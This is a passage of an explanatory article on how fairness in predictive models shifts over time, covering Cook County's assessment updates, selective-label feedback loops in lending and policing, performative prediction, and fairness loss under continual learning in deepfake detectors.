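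Part of a negative slope comes from noise in sale prices. A seller in a hurry may accept a low price, which makes the home look both cheap and over-assessed even if its assessed value is right. Changes in the slope are therefore more informative than its level.

### Chicago's gain in 2021

Chicago's slope was about −0.43 in 2020. Over the two years after the new model took effect, it averaged 0.216 higher than expected from the trend in the other regions, which removed about half of the relative over-assessment of cheap homes. The assessed value of a $200,000 home fell by about 19% relative to that of a $543,000 home. If the whole change came from lowering the cheaper home's value, its owner saved about $660 a year. Owners of expensive homes appeal more often, but appeals did not reverse this improvement.

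The statistical evidence is weaker than a sample of 176,567 sales would normally provide, because the county introduced the model region by region, in only three regions. Using a method designed for few groups, Liu finds P = 0.029 when the analysis also accounts for neighbourhoods' racial composition and P = 0.083 when it considers price alone. Treating the 38 townships as independent gives P < 0.01 but probably overstates the certainty. The timing supports the result, because the slope changed in the first quarter of the new values and showed no clear trend beforehand.

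Liu attributes the gain to better prediction. The old regressions applied the same coefficients to every home in a township, which pulled estimates towards the middle and overvalued cheap homes. The average error in Chicago's valuations fell from 40% in 2018 to 28% in 2021.

Not all of that improvement came from the update. On the same 2021 sales, in neighbourhoods that Liu could rank by price, the average error was 35% with the old values and 28% with the new ones. In the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods, the average error fell from 86% in 2018 to 50% in 2021 with the old values, and the new values reduced it to 44%. Rising prices had probably caught up with many of the excessive valuations before the new model was introduced.

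The results on race depend on whether the comparison accounts for sale price. In 2018 and 2019, Chicago neighbourhoods with more Black and Hispanic residents had higher ratios of assessed value to price. Among homes that sold for the same price, however, the ratio was lower in these neighbourhoods. The new model reduced this second difference by about a third, raising assessed values in minority neighbourhoods relative to those of equally priced homes elsewhere. This effect is less certain (P = 0.12), and similar changes followed updates in the suburbs.

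### How the South became fairer without an update

In 2017 the South's slope was −0.46, about as bad as Chicago's. By 2020 it was −0.38, although the county had not yet changed the 2017 values. A home that sold for half as much as another had a ratio 38% higher in 2017 and 30% higher in 2020.

Prices had risen fastest in the cheapest neighbourhoods. If the county values a home at $130,000 when it would sell for $100,000, the home is over-assessed by 30%. If its price then rises to $130,000 and the assessed value stays the same, the error disappears. The effect is smaller for an expensive home whose price rises more slowly.

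The overall improvement is uncertain. The two slopes have standard errors of 0.056 and 0.063, but Liu gives none for the change between them. If the estimates were independent, the change of 0.083 would have a standard error of about 0.084. The true standard error may be smaller, because both estimates come from the same townships. The evidence is clearer for differences between neighbourhoods than between individual homes. The neighbourhood slope rose from −0.23 to −0.05, a change of about twice its standard error, calculated in the same way.

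### Why the South's 2023 update did not make it fairer

The new model reached the South in 2023. On that year's sales, it reduced the average error from 36.4% to 26.6%. But the price slope went from −0.385 with the old values to −0.432 with the new ones. Compared with the trend in the other regions, the update changed the slope by 0.007, with a standard error of 0.033. Liu also found no improvement in other versions of this comparison, and their 95% confidence intervals exclude a gain of more than 0.08, whereas the gain in Chicago was 0.216.

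Liu gives two reasons. First, rising prices had already removed the bias between cheap and expensive neighbourhoods, so the update had less to correct. By 2023 the slope between neighbourhoods under the old values was slightly positive, at 0.05. Second, the price trend in the training data had ended. Prices in the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods rose by 24% in 2021 and 19% in 2022, much faster than in the most expensive fifth. In 2023 they rose by only 4%, compared with 6% in the most expensive fifth. The new values were too high in the neighbourhoods where prices had been rising fastest, and the slope between neighbourhoods fell to −0.08.

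In Chicago, prices kept rising faster in cheap neighbourhoods after the 2021 update. The new values soon became too low where prices grew fastest, which helped owners of cheap homes. Liu estimates that about half of the difference between the two regions' changes in this slope came from their starting points and half from where the new values ended up.

The price-trend explanation is plausible but unproven. A difference of two percentage points in one year's growth seems small for the effect it has to explain. In the northern suburbs, the 2022 values were also too high where prices had risen fastest. It is unclear whether a trend had ended there too, because Liu tracks prices by neighbourhood tier only in Chicago and the South.

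Liu also trained two models on archived data from the South, a flexible one of the same type as the county's and a simpler regression. From 2019 to 2022, the flexible model was about as accurate as the regression or slightly better. In 2023, its average error was 0.7 points higher than the regression's (standard error 0.2). This fits the idea that a flexible model follows a recent trend closely and loses more accuracy when that trend ends. But neither was the county's actual model, and the 2023 test used a different data archive and prediction date.

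### Seven updates compared

The table compares Liu's figures for the seven updates from 2019 to 2025. It gives the price slope when the county set a region's values, the slope for the same values measured on sales three years later, and the slope after the update. Each slope has a standard error between 0.02 and 0.07.

| Region and period | At the start | Old values, three years later | After the update |
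|---|---|---|---|
| North, 2016–2019 | −0.25 | −0.23 | −0.23 |
| South, 2017–2020 | −0.46 | −0.38 | −0.36 |
| Chicago, 2018–2021 | −0.44 | −0.39 | −0.20 |
| North, 2019–2022 | −0.23 | −0.23 | −0.21 |
| South, 2020–2023 | −0.36 | −0.39 | −0.43 |
| Chicago, 2021–2024 | −0.20 | −0.26 | −0.29 |
| North, 2022–2025 | −0.21 | −0.30 | −0.19 |

While values stayed fixed, the slope moved towards zero in the periods that ended by 2021 and away from zero in those that ended in 2023 or later. Most of these movements are small compared with their uncertainty. The clearest is in the North after 2022, where the slope worsened by 0.086 before the 2025 update reversed this. That update improved the North's slope by 0.105 relative to the South's, with a standard error of 0.028.

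The North gained little from the new model in 2022, when its values were already fairly accurate, but it did gain from an update to the same kind of model three years later. The benefit of an update therefore depends partly on what has happened since the last one, so Liu argues for timing fairness audits by price movements rather than by the calendar.

### What if the values had been fair at the start?

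Chicago's 2021 values are the closest either study comes to a system corrected for bias. That year the assessor added a step meant to prevent over-assessment of cheap homes. The step divided the homes in each township into fifths by predicted value and shifted each fifth so that its typical ratio of value to sale price moved towards one. The slope of these values then went from −0.20 to −0.26 in three years, but a change of that size could be due to chance. The 2024 model left out the step but still kept about two thirds of the improvement since 2018, so the step was probably not the main source of Chicago's gain.

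The price changes that made the South's assessed values fairer would have made accurate values unfair. Suppose one home sold for twice as much as another in 2017. Ignoring noise in sale prices and changes in which homes sold, the South's slopes imply that by 2020 it would have sold for only about 1.8 times as much. The county had valued the more expensive home at about 1.45 times the cheaper one, so the change in prices brought the true ratio closer to the assessed one. If the county had valued both homes correctly in 2017, the assessed ratio would have stayed at 2 while the true ratio fell to 1.8, leaving the expensive home over-assessed by about 10% relative to the cheaper one.

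## What happens when a model is retrained on the results of its own decisions?

Cook County's assessor could check the county's values against the price of any home that sold, but a lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. If the lender retrains its model on these records, the model can repeat its earlier mistakes and preserve a gap between groups, even if the population never changes. The EU's AI Act requires developers of some high-risk systems to limit such feedback loops.

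### Labels only for the approved

Researchers call outcomes that depend on an earlier decision selective labels. The loop works like this:

1. The lender's old records include 20 self-employed people from group B, and 10 of them defaulted in a recession.
2. The model gives similar applicants a score of about 0.5. The threshold is 0.7, so the lender refuses them all.
3. The economy recovers, and 80% of them would now repay. The lender doesn't find out, because none of them gets a loan.
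4. The lender retrains. With a growing window, the same 20 records still produce a score of about 0.5. With a sliding window, the records drop out, and the model has to extrapolate from other kinds of applicants.

Retraining can correct excessive optimism about a group but not excessive pessimism. If the lender approves too many people of some type, their defaults appear in a later batch of data, and the retrained model gives that type a lower score.

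The usual fairness checks can miss this. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that the equal opportunity gap is always zero if the lender measures it only on people it approved. Everyone in that data got a loan, so the true positive rate is 100% in both groups. The demographic parity gap needs no labels, so the lender can still measure it correctly.

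Repeating the bias correction doesn't solve the problem either. In the first lender example, where 60% of group A and 20% of group B would repay, reweighing should give group B's repayers a weight of 2. Reweighing based only on the 44 people the lender approved gives a weight of 1.45, because the approved members of group B repay far more often than the group as a whole.

The lender could fill in the missing labels with predictions, but errors in the predictions then distort the measured gap. For the difference in prevalence, Valdrighi and colleagues show that

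measured gap = true gap + (refusal rate in A × error in A) − (refusal rate in B × error in B)

where the error is how far the predictions overestimate repayment among the people refused. The lender refuses 44% of group A and 68% of group B. If its predictions are 10 points too high in both groups, it measures a gap of 37.6 points instead of 40. Equal errors still distort the comparison, because the lender guesses more of group B's labels.

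*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) constructs an extreme case. Everyone in a population would repay a loan, but the lender's model approves only the 10% who have some feature. Everyone approved has the feature and repays, so retraining on their results makes the model rely on the feature as heavily as its settings allow. With labels for the whole population, the same procedure would give the feature no weight, so the two models are as far apart as possible even though the population has not changed.

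### Two police districts with equal crime

Police patrols produce a similar loop, because officers discover crime only where they go. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a city with two districts and one officer. Each day the officer visits one district, chosen with probability proportional to the number of crimes already recorded there. If the officer finds a crime, it is added to that district's record.

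Suppose crime is equally common in both districts, but district A starts with 60 records and district B with 40. The officer visits A 60% of the time, so on average 60% of the crimes the officer finds are in A. The expected split stays at 60/40 no matter how often the model is retrained.

In any one city, the split drifts and then settles at a random value, with nothing pulling it towards the correct 50%. Ensign and colleagues show that this value follows a beta distribution, which here has a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. If the districts had started with 6 and 4 records, the standard deviation would be 15 points.

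If the city instead sends every patrol to the district with more records, all new finds come from A. A's share of the records rises to 80% after 100 finds and 96% after 900, and keeps rising towards 100%.

Sending patrols in proportion to recorded crime can also concentrate them in one area if crime rates differ. Ensign and colleagues prove that when officers find a crime on 10% of visits to area A and 11% of visits to area B, all patrols eventually go to B. Each record in B leads to new records 10% faster than each record in A, so B's share of the records and patrols keeps growing.

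But this can take a very long time. Without random variation, two districts that start with 50 records each reach a 60/40 split after about 7,200 records, and a 90/10 split only after more than a trillion. The split grows faster if the districts differ more in crime. It also grows faster if the model forgets old records, because each new one then counts for more.

Ensign and colleagues simulated 1,000 days of patrols in two districts of Oakland, California, with 609 and 379 past incidents. They used estimates of drug use as the true crime rates and let 1% of records expire each day. Patrols in proportion to crime would have gone to the first district 57% of the time, but the simulation ended up sending all of them there. The researchers report similar results when records did not expire.

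Training on crimes that residents report helps, because those reports don't depend on where officers go. If reported crimes and crimes that officers discover count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the first district about 60% of patrols, close to the correct 57%. This assumes that residents in both districts report crime at its true rate.

The correction is to weight each find by the chance of observing it:

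weight of a find = 1 / share of patrols sent to that district

If district A gets 60% of patrols and district B gets 40%, each crime that officers find counts as 1.67 in A and 2.5 in B. If crime is equal and officers find 60 crimes in A and 40 in B, both weighted totals are 100. Ensign and colleagues achieve the same effect by randomly discarding finds, more often in the district with more patrols. They tested this in 300 one-year simulations of patrols directed by PredPol, a commercial policing program. The uncorrected predictions varied wildly between runs, while the corrected ones fluctuated noisily around the right ratio.

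The weights work only if every district has some chance of a visit. A lender with a fixed threshold never lends to applicants below it, so it has no records of them to weight.

### When does repeated retraining settle?

In the policing example, the model changes what officers record but not how much crime there is. Models can also change people's behaviour. For example, applicants who learn that a lender favours low credit-card balances may pay theirs down before applying. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study models that change the population they are used on, and ask whether repeated retraining eventually reaches a stable model, one that already best fits the population it produces.

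It does if

ε × β / γ < 1

where

- ε is how much the population changes when the model changes,
- β is how much a change in the data alters the direction in which training pushes the model, and
- γ is how steeply the training loss curves upwards around its minimum, which measures how firmly the data determine the best model.

Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most this ratio. At a ratio of 0.5, five retrainings leave at most about 3% of the original distance. At 0.9, it can take 22 retrainings to cut the distance by 90%.

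The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any of the assumptions fails. Strong convexity, one of these assumptions, requires a bowl-shaped loss with a single minimum, which rules out most neural networks. Perdomo and colleagues give a toy example in which retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever, although ½ would be the best choice.

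The result also assumes that the developer trains only on the latest population and has labels for everyone in it. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining settles in a broader class of problems when it also uses data from earlier rounds. This favors a longer window when the model itself causes the shift, but when rents or prices cause it, old data can be misleading, as in the earlier examples.

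### Why can a stable model be unfair?

A stable model gives the developer no reason to change it, but it may serve one group much better than another. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024) show this with two constructed examples in *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction*.

In one example, applicants have a feature spread evenly between 0 and 1, and those above 0.5 are qualified. Applicants can raise the feature without becoming more qualified. Group A, with 70% of the population, can raise it by 0.2 times the current threshold, while group B can raise it by only 0.01 times the threshold. Each retraining chooses the most accurate threshold overall, which is the one that fits group A because it is larger. The threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.62 and 0.624, and settles at 0.625.

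The stable model is right about everyone in group A but only 88% of group B. All of its errors are refusals of qualified people, who make up half of group B, so its true positive rate there is 76%, compared with 100% in group A. The threshold that protects the lender against inflated features in group A causes these refusals in group B.

The other example concerns polarization, in which one group takes over the population as others leave. Everyone in group A has the value 1, and everyone in group B has 0. The model predicts a single number for everybody, so its best prediction equals group A's share of the population, which starts at 0.7. Group B has the larger error, and some of its members leave. Group A's share rises to 0.74, the prediction moves closer to group A, and more of group B leaves. By about the sixth round, everyone in group B has left. The gap in error between the groups has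 disappeared from the data because only group A remains.

These examples prove that stable models can be unfair, but not that they usually are. The examples also depend on the researchers' assumptions about how people respond to a model's decisions.

### Fairness corrections that stop retraining from settling

Repeating a bias correction in every round can make retraining less stable. One of the two common corrections that Jin and colleagues examined adds a penalty when the groups' losses differ. This penalty can give the training loss more than one minimum, and retraining is then no longer guaranteed to settle. In the version published in 2026, Jin, Xie and colleagues also report a simulation in which retraining with this penalty failed to settle.

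The other correction, distributionally robust optimization, trains the model for the worst plausible mix of groups. In one example, group A has the value 1, group B has the value −1, and each group grows when the prediction moves towards its value. The correction gives extra weight to whichever group currently has the larger error. The prediction moves to 0.2, which favours group A, so the next round gives extra weight to group B and moves the prediction to −0.2. The prediction then alternates between these two values forever.

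Jin and colleagues propose three alternatives, including a penalty on the square of each group's loss. For all three, they prove that retraining settles at a stable point if the population responds weakly enough to the model. The stronger the correction, the weaker that response has to be, so a developer who wants a smaller gap between the groups' losses has less assurance that retraining will settle. They also prove that a stronger squared-loss penalty never widens the gap at the stable point. That proof covers two groups that change only in size, and assumes that the larger group always has the lower loss.

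The tests of the three methods used 10,000 simulated people over 30 rounds, and real credit records with simulated responses. All three methods reduced the gap in the simulated population. On the credit records, two left it almost unchanged at about 0.047, and only a penalty on each individual's squared loss reduced it clearly. None of the tests involved people responding to a real model.

### When a decision changes the outcome

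A model can also look unfair because decision-makers use it to help people. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (Mishler and Dalmasso, 2022) simulates a model that predicts whether loan applicants will become homeowners. In the simulation, a loan multiplies an applicant's odds of owning a home by ten, which raises the chance for low-income applicants from 30% to 81%.

Before the model is introduced, lenders approve 30% of low-income applicants in both groups, and 45% of all low-income applicants in each group become homeowners. The model predicts that low-income applicants won't own a home, which is right for 55% of them. Loan officers then approve more people with this prediction in the poorer group, as a form of affirmative action. If their approval rate rises from 30% to 80%, then 71% of them become homeowners, and the prediction is right for only 29%, compared with 55% in the other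 group.

The extra loans cause a concept shift. This doesn't affect the demographic parity gap, but Mishler and Dalmasso show that it can break equalized odds. In this example, however, the new equalized odds gap comes from loans that left the poorer group better off, so an auditor who looked only at the gap would wrongly conclude that the group had been harmed.

Retraining could then undo the benefit. In the new records, most low-income people in the poorer group become homeowners, so a retrained model that uses group membership would predict success for them. If officers gave the extra loans because of the negative prediction, they might stop giving them. A hospital has the same problem when it treats high-risk patients successfully and then trains a new model on the good results.

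Mishler and Dalmasso recommend predicting what would happen without the intervention, such as a loan, and judging fairness by that outcome. The decisions can then change without affecting the measure. But nobody can observe what would have happened to borrowers without the loan, so the developer has to estimate it from similar people who did not get one. This works only if the data contain everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome.

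### Labels from the model while applicants adapt

Developers who lack labels sometimes use the current model to generate them. *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (Xie and Zhang, 2024) examines what happens when applicants also adapt to each new model. In the main experiments, every round adds 2,000 labels from the model and only 100 from people. Applicants genuinely improve their features, for example by learning a skill, but only enough to be accepted.

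Suppose 100 applicants reach the threshold and the model labels them all as qualified, though only 70 are. The next model learns from these labels that everyone at the old threshold is qualified, so it accepts more people. Xie and Zhang prove that the acceptance rate rises in every round, and reaches 100% if humans supply too small a share of the labels.

The share of applicants who are really qualified can fall at the same time, because a lower bar gives them less reason to improve. The proofs assume that the model fits its training data perfectly and that higher feature values always make people more likely to be qualified. Proving that the qualification rate falls also requires conditions on how features are distributed. Experiments on simulated data and two credit datasets, some of which broke these assumptions, showed the same pattern.

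The remedy is to draw labels at random according to the model's probabilities. If the model gives each of the 100 applicants a 70% chance of a positive label, about 70 get one, and retraining on the new data no longer makes the model more lenient.

This stabilises the process but doesn't make it fair. Xie and Zhang consider two identical groups, where the people who supply labels overrate one and underrate the other:

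| Labels for the overrated group | Labels for the underrated group | Gap in acceptance rates |
|---|---|---|
| Model's yes or no | Model's yes or no | Remains until the model accepts everyone |
| Drawn at random | Drawn at random | Stays the same |
| Drawn at random | Model's yes or no | Closes, then opens in the other direction |

In one simulation of the last arrangement, the gap was smallest in the fifth round. Xie and Zhang suggest that the developer could stop retraining then. But the method works by letting labels for one group become more and more inflated, so the small gap doesn't mean the model judges both groups accurately.

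They also studied a developer who enforces equal acceptance rates in every round. Under this rule, the disadvantaged group stays behind if applicants know the threshold accurately enough, meaning that the group would still have a lower acceptance rate if the developer dropped the rule. Without the rule, the group can overtake the other in some populations. The rule probably has this effect because it lowers the group's threshold, which reduces the incentive to improve. The result doesn't show that the rule makes the group worse off overall, since its members get equal acceptance rates while the rule is in force.

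### Many generations of synthetic data

Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, followed this process over up to 40 generations of image models. In one set of experiments, each new classifier learned from the previous classifier's labels. In another, the labels still came from the previous classifier, and the images came from a generator trained on the previous generator's output.

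| Dataset | Effect of labels from the previous classifier | Generations until synthetic images became useless for training |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured handwritten digits | Accuracy fell by 10–15% over 40 generations | 15 |
| Coloured house numbers | Accuracy fell by 10–15%, and two fairness gaps grew by about 20 points | 5 |
| FairFace (faces) | Accuracy fell from 57% to chance within 10 generations | 1–5 |
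| CelebA (celebrity faces) | Accuracy fell almost to chance immediately | 1–5 |

In CelebA, where gender defined the groups, the smaller group eventually disappeared from the generated pictures. The digit results are better evidence of a gradual feedback loop than the face results, because the first FairFace classifier was barely better than chance at a binary task and the first CelebA generator already misrepresented the original data.

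A developer who didn't know about the loop would have missed the decline. When Wyllie and colleagues scored each classifier against its predecessor's labels, it seemed nearly 100% accurate and had no equalized odds gap. They saw the decline when they used the original labels instead. A lender has the same problem if it tests a new model on labels that an old model supplied.

Resampling the training data to balance groups and labels reduced the demographic parity and equalized odds gaps on three of the four datasets. On the handwritten digits, though, the equalized odds gap began to grow again after about 15 generations. Resampling did not help on FairFace, because the generator produced too few pictures of people who weren't white.

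Using real data for half of the training set slowed the decline considerably. This agrees with *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022), which finds that models amplify bias less when people supply more of the labels and when a model's outputs match the proportions in its training data.

A similar loop occurs when language models are repeatedly trained on their own output. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) reports that such models became less fair well before the usual signs of deterioration appeared. Differences between groups grew even while the models got better at predicting text.

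### What does it cost to break the loop?

The most direct remedy for selective labels is exploration: approving a random sample of the applicants the model would reject. Suppose a lender rejects 1,000 applicants, then approves 50 of them at random. If 30% of the 50 repay, 35 default. At a loss of $5,000 per default and a profit of $1,000 per repaid loan, the lender loses $160,000 to obtain 50 labels. The borrowers who default are left with debts and damaged credit records.

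A repayment rate estimated from 50 labels is imprecise. Its standard error is 6.5 percentage points, and if only 10 of the 50 people are in group B, the standard error for that group is about 14 points. Each randomly approved person also represents 20 refused applicants, so one extra default can noticeably change the next model.

Valdrighi and colleagues reduce this noise by pooling approvals from all earlier rounds. If the lender has a 5% chance of approving a certain type of applicant in each of ten rounds, the chance of approving that type at least once is about 40%, so the weights can be much smaller. But their method assumes that people with the same features repay equally often in every round, which rules out concept shift.

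Their later paper avoids random approvals. The lender states a range for each refused applicant's chance of repaying, and retrains for the worst case within that range. The resulting model stays within a bounded distance of the one that full labels would give. For a common type of model, the bound after one retraining is proportional to

share of applicants refused × average width of the range for those refused

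If the lender refuses 56% of applicants and knows nothing about them, the range runs from 0 to 1, and the product of the refusal rate and the range's width is 0.56. If the lender can narrow the range to 20 percentage points, the product falls to 0.11. In simulated lending, the method nearly matched retraining with all labels. It costs less than exploration, but the guarantee fails if the true chance lies outside the range.

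Ensign et al. and Valdrighi et al. tested their remedies only in simulations, so their results don't show what the remedies would cost a bank or police force, or whether the public would accept random decisions. The problem arose in practice in the first test of Amsterdam's Smart Check, where experts re-examined only flagged applications, so they could count wrong flags but not the cases the model missed. The city could have estimated the missed cases in each group by checking a random sample of the other applications, but that would have meant investigating people it had no reason to suspect.

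## Which groups does a model forget when it learns from new data?

A developer who retrains a simple classifier usually refits it from scratch, so old records count as long as they stay in the training data. Refitting a large neural network takes far more computing time, so developers often continue training the existing network on the new data alone. The network then gets worse at older cases, and the decline can be much larger for some groups than for others. *Time to Fake It* (Das, Böse and colleagues, 2026) tested six methods for limiting this loss in software that detects faked photographs. All six left larger gaps between groups than the original detector had.

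### How a network forgets

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers it uses to turn an input into a prediction. It uses the same weights for old and new cases. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) explains that catastrophic forgetting, the abrupt loss of an earlier ability, happens when training on a new task changes weights that an earlier task depended on.

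Suppose the lender's network has learned that self-employed applicants in group B often repay despite thin credit records. In the next batch, most people with thin records are young borrowers who defaulted. Updating on that batch lowers the scores of everyone with a thin record, including the self-employed applicants in group B, who still often repay. Most applicants in group A have long records, so their scores hardly change.

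Park, Kim and Whang (2024), in *Fair Class-Incremental Learning using Sample Weighting*, describe this with gradients. A group's gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the group's loss (a measure of its prediction errors) would rise if that weight increased. Training moves the weights against the gradient of the new data, so

new loss of a group ≈ old loss − step size × (group's gradient · gradient of the new data)

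The dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. For example, a network might have two weights and a step size of 0.1. If the gradient is (1, 0) for group A, (0, 1) for group B and (1, −2) for the new batch, group A's loss falls by 0.1 and group B's rises by 0.2. If group B already had the larger loss, the gap between the groups grows. The formula is an approximation, and Park and colleagues found that it was inaccurate at the start of training on a new task but became more accurate as training went on.

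They also simulated the effect with three clusters of points. After a network had learned the first two, they trained it on a third that lay close to the second. Even though the training data still included some old examples, accuracy on the second cluster fell, while accuracy on the first stayed the same. A group of any size is therefore at risk when new data resemble its examples but have different labels. Their remedy gives less weight to new examples that would hurt performance on the worse-off group, but the developer has to know which group each stored example belongs to.

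### Replay, protected weights and prompts

Continual learning methods update a network step by step while trying to preserve what it has already learned. *LibContinual* (2025), a software library, sorts these methods into five families. The six methods that Das and colleagues tested each use one of three approaches.

With replay, the developer keeps a small store of old examples and mixes them with the new ones, which approximates training on all the data. DER++ also stores the network's earlier outputs for these examples and penalises later outputs that differ from them. GradMatch stores examples whose combined gradient is close to that of the full data.

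A second approach protects the weights that matter most for old data. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which the 2016 paper introduced, adds a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = (λ / 2) × sum over all weights of [importance × (new weight − old weight)²]

The importance of a weight measures how much changing it affects the network's predictions on old data, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training can still change unimportant weights with little penalty, and the developer doesn't have to store old examples.

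The third approach freezes a large pre-trained network and trains a small set of extra inputs, called a prompt, for each dataset. New data can't overwrite the frozen weights. But the system has to identify which dataset each new image resembles in order to choose a prompt, and the wrong prompt can produce the wrong answer. S-Prompts, PINA and SOYO are three versions of this approach.

### A deepfake detector updated on eleven datasets

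Das and colleagues trained a detector to tell real faces from deepfakes, which are faces that AI has generated or altered. They used 11 datasets in order of publication, from January 2019 to September 2023. Each dataset contained fakes from a different source, starting with face swaps and ending with the image generator Stable Diffusion. The test images had labels for gender, five age groups and ten skin tones, from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest).

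Training never used these labels and included no bias correction, so the study can't show how long a correction lasts.

The researchers tested six continual learning methods, plain updating on each new dataset, and training on all data so far, each with five random seeds. Training on all the data kept average accuracy on the datasets seen so far near 99%. With plain updating, it fell to 46.6% by the fifth dataset and recovered only modestly. After the last dataset, SOYO averaged about 93%, and DER++ and GradMatch about 88%.

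A true positive is a fake that the detector catches, and a false positive is a real face that it calls fake. The accuracy gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group accuracy. Equal opportunity is the average distance between each group's true positive rate and the overall rate. Equalized odds adds the same average for false positive rates. All figures in the table are for the first dataset, and every row except the first shows the gaps after training on all 11 datasets.

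| Training method | Equalized odds, skin tone | Equal opportunity, skin tone | Accuracy, skin tone | Accuracy, age | Equalized odds, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (first dataset only) | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.070 | 0.060 | 0.004 |
| All data kept | 0.115 | 0.003 | 0.062 | 0.020 | 0.002 |
| Plain updating | 0.445 | 0.206 | 0.414 | 0.104 | 0.172 |
| EWC | 0.388 | 0.173 | 0.457 | 0.109 | 0.154 |
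| DER++ | 0.281 | 0.096 | 0.288 | 0.215 | 0.050 |
| GradMatch | 0.249 | 0.064 | 0.231 | 0.221 | 0.081 |
| S-Prompts | 0.213 | 0.079 | 0.286 | 0.166 | 0.024 |
| PINA | 0.241 | 0.103 | 0.531 | 0.110 | 0.023 |
| SOYO | 0.231 | 0.094 | 0.547 | 0.137 | 0.011 |

Das and colleagues also measured demographic parity and grouped people by gender and skin tone combined. Six continual learning methods, four measures and four ways of grouping people give 96 comparisons with the starting point, and the gap grew in all of them. The methods still usually reduced the harm that updating does, leaving a smaller gap than plain updating in 76 of the 96 cases. Of the 20 exceptions, 16 concern age, and some of those differences are too small to distinguish from random variation between seeds.

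The original detector caught fakes about equally well for all skin tones. Differences in true positive rates contributed only 0.002 to its equalized odds gap of 0.119, and differences in false alarm rates contributed the rest. Under plain updating, the contribution from true positive rates grew to 0.206 and the contribution from false alarm rates doubled to 0.239. Under SOYO, true positive rates contributed 0.094 and false alarm rates 0.137, so most of the growth came from a wider difference between skin tones in how often the detector missed fakes.

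SOYO forgot the least, yet it had an accuracy gap of 0.547. This isn't directly comparable with the starting figure of 0.070, which comes from the ordinary detector. The prompt methods begin from a different model, so SOYO may have had part of this gap from the beginning. The measure also compares the best and worst of ten groups, so one group with low accuracy is enough to make it large. Das and colleagues report marked deterioration for skin tones 2, 3 and 10, which a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed, because that stayed above 90% on the first dataset.

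On other datasets too, the size of the harm did not track the overall loss of accuracy. With DER++, accuracy on the third dataset fell by only about 6%, but the accuracy gap between age groups grew more there than on any other dataset.

### Are the forgotten groups simply the rare ones?

Children, older people, and people with very light or very dark skin often fared worst. Many of these groups are rare in the data, so a shortage of examples could explain this. To test that explanation, Das and colleagues took one method of each kind and compared each group's share of the training data with a measure of how well the method preserves knowledge about that group.

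Each group's share of the examples stored with GradMatch closely followed its share of the data. The store holds 3,000 images, so a group that makes up 1% of the data gets about 30, spread over all the datasets. This scarcity may explain why the model forgets small groups.

Children and older people were about equally rare, but SOYO chose the prompt for the right dataset as often for children as for adults. Dark skin tones (8 to 10) were more common than light ones (1 to 3), yet SOYO chose correctly less than 50% of the time for dark tones and 50–60% of the time for light ones.

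For elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the weights that matter for each group were compared with the weights that matter for the whole dataset. Men and women with light skin were rare and poorly protected, as the scarcity explanation predicts. But women with dark skin, who made up about 12% of the data, were better protected than women with medium skin, who made up about 34%.

Scarcity therefore only partly explains which groups a model forgets. Das and colleagues suspect that the features the network learns also matter, since SOYO chooses prompts by how similar images look. This fits Park and colleagues' account, in which the harm to a group depends on the direction in which new data move the weights. But the evidence is indirect, because the test doesn't show how many errors came from wrong prompts or weak protection. Retraining the detectors with equal numbers of images from each group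 would test this more directly.

### Why did other studies find that continual learning improves fairness?

Three earlier studies reported that continual learning can make models fairer. None trained a model on data in chronological order, and each changed something different between training steps.

In *Domain-Incremental Continual Learning for Mitigating Bias*, Churamani, Kara and Gunes (2021) trained a network to recognise facial expressions in photographs first of men and then of women, or of one race after another. They defined fairness as the lowest group accuracy divided by the highest, so 1 is best. The table shows some of their results for gender. Synaptic intelligence, like EWC, protects important weights.

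| Training method | Accuracy for men | Accuracy for women | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain updating | 59.6% | 71.4% | 0.834 |
| All data at once | 70.4% | 74.6% | 0.944 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 71.8% | 72.5% | 0.990 |
| Replay | 72.2% | 77.8% | 0.928 |

Training the network on one group at a time, and then protecting what it learned from each, is itself a way to balance groups. Das and colleagues object that real data don't arrive sorted by gender or race. The fairness score is also a doubtful guide, because replay got a lower fairness score than synaptic intelligence even though it was more accurate for both men and women.

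*Fairness Evolution in Continual Learning for Medical Imaging* (Ceccon, Fabris and colleagues, 2024) examined what happens when the diseases a model must learn change. A network learned to recognise 12 conditions in chest X-rays in five steps, and each step supplied labels only for its own conditions. The researchers compared true positive rates for people under 20 and over 60. On one dataset, training on everything at once gave a gap of 14.8 points in favour of the younger group. Pseudo-labelling, in which the previous model supplies the missing labels for old conditions, gave a gap of 6.1 points.

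But pseudo-labelling also lowered the AUC from 0.78 to 0.69. Plain updating had a gap of only 1.4 points, but its AUC was 0.55, which is barely better than guessing. On a second dataset, a 2.4-point gap in favour of older people became a 4.3-point gap in favour of the young. The measure also averages differences over conditions, so a ten-point advantage for the young on one disease cancels out a ten-point advantage for the old on another. Ceccon and colleagues call the fairness results unpredictable, so their study is weak evidence that continual learning improves fairness.

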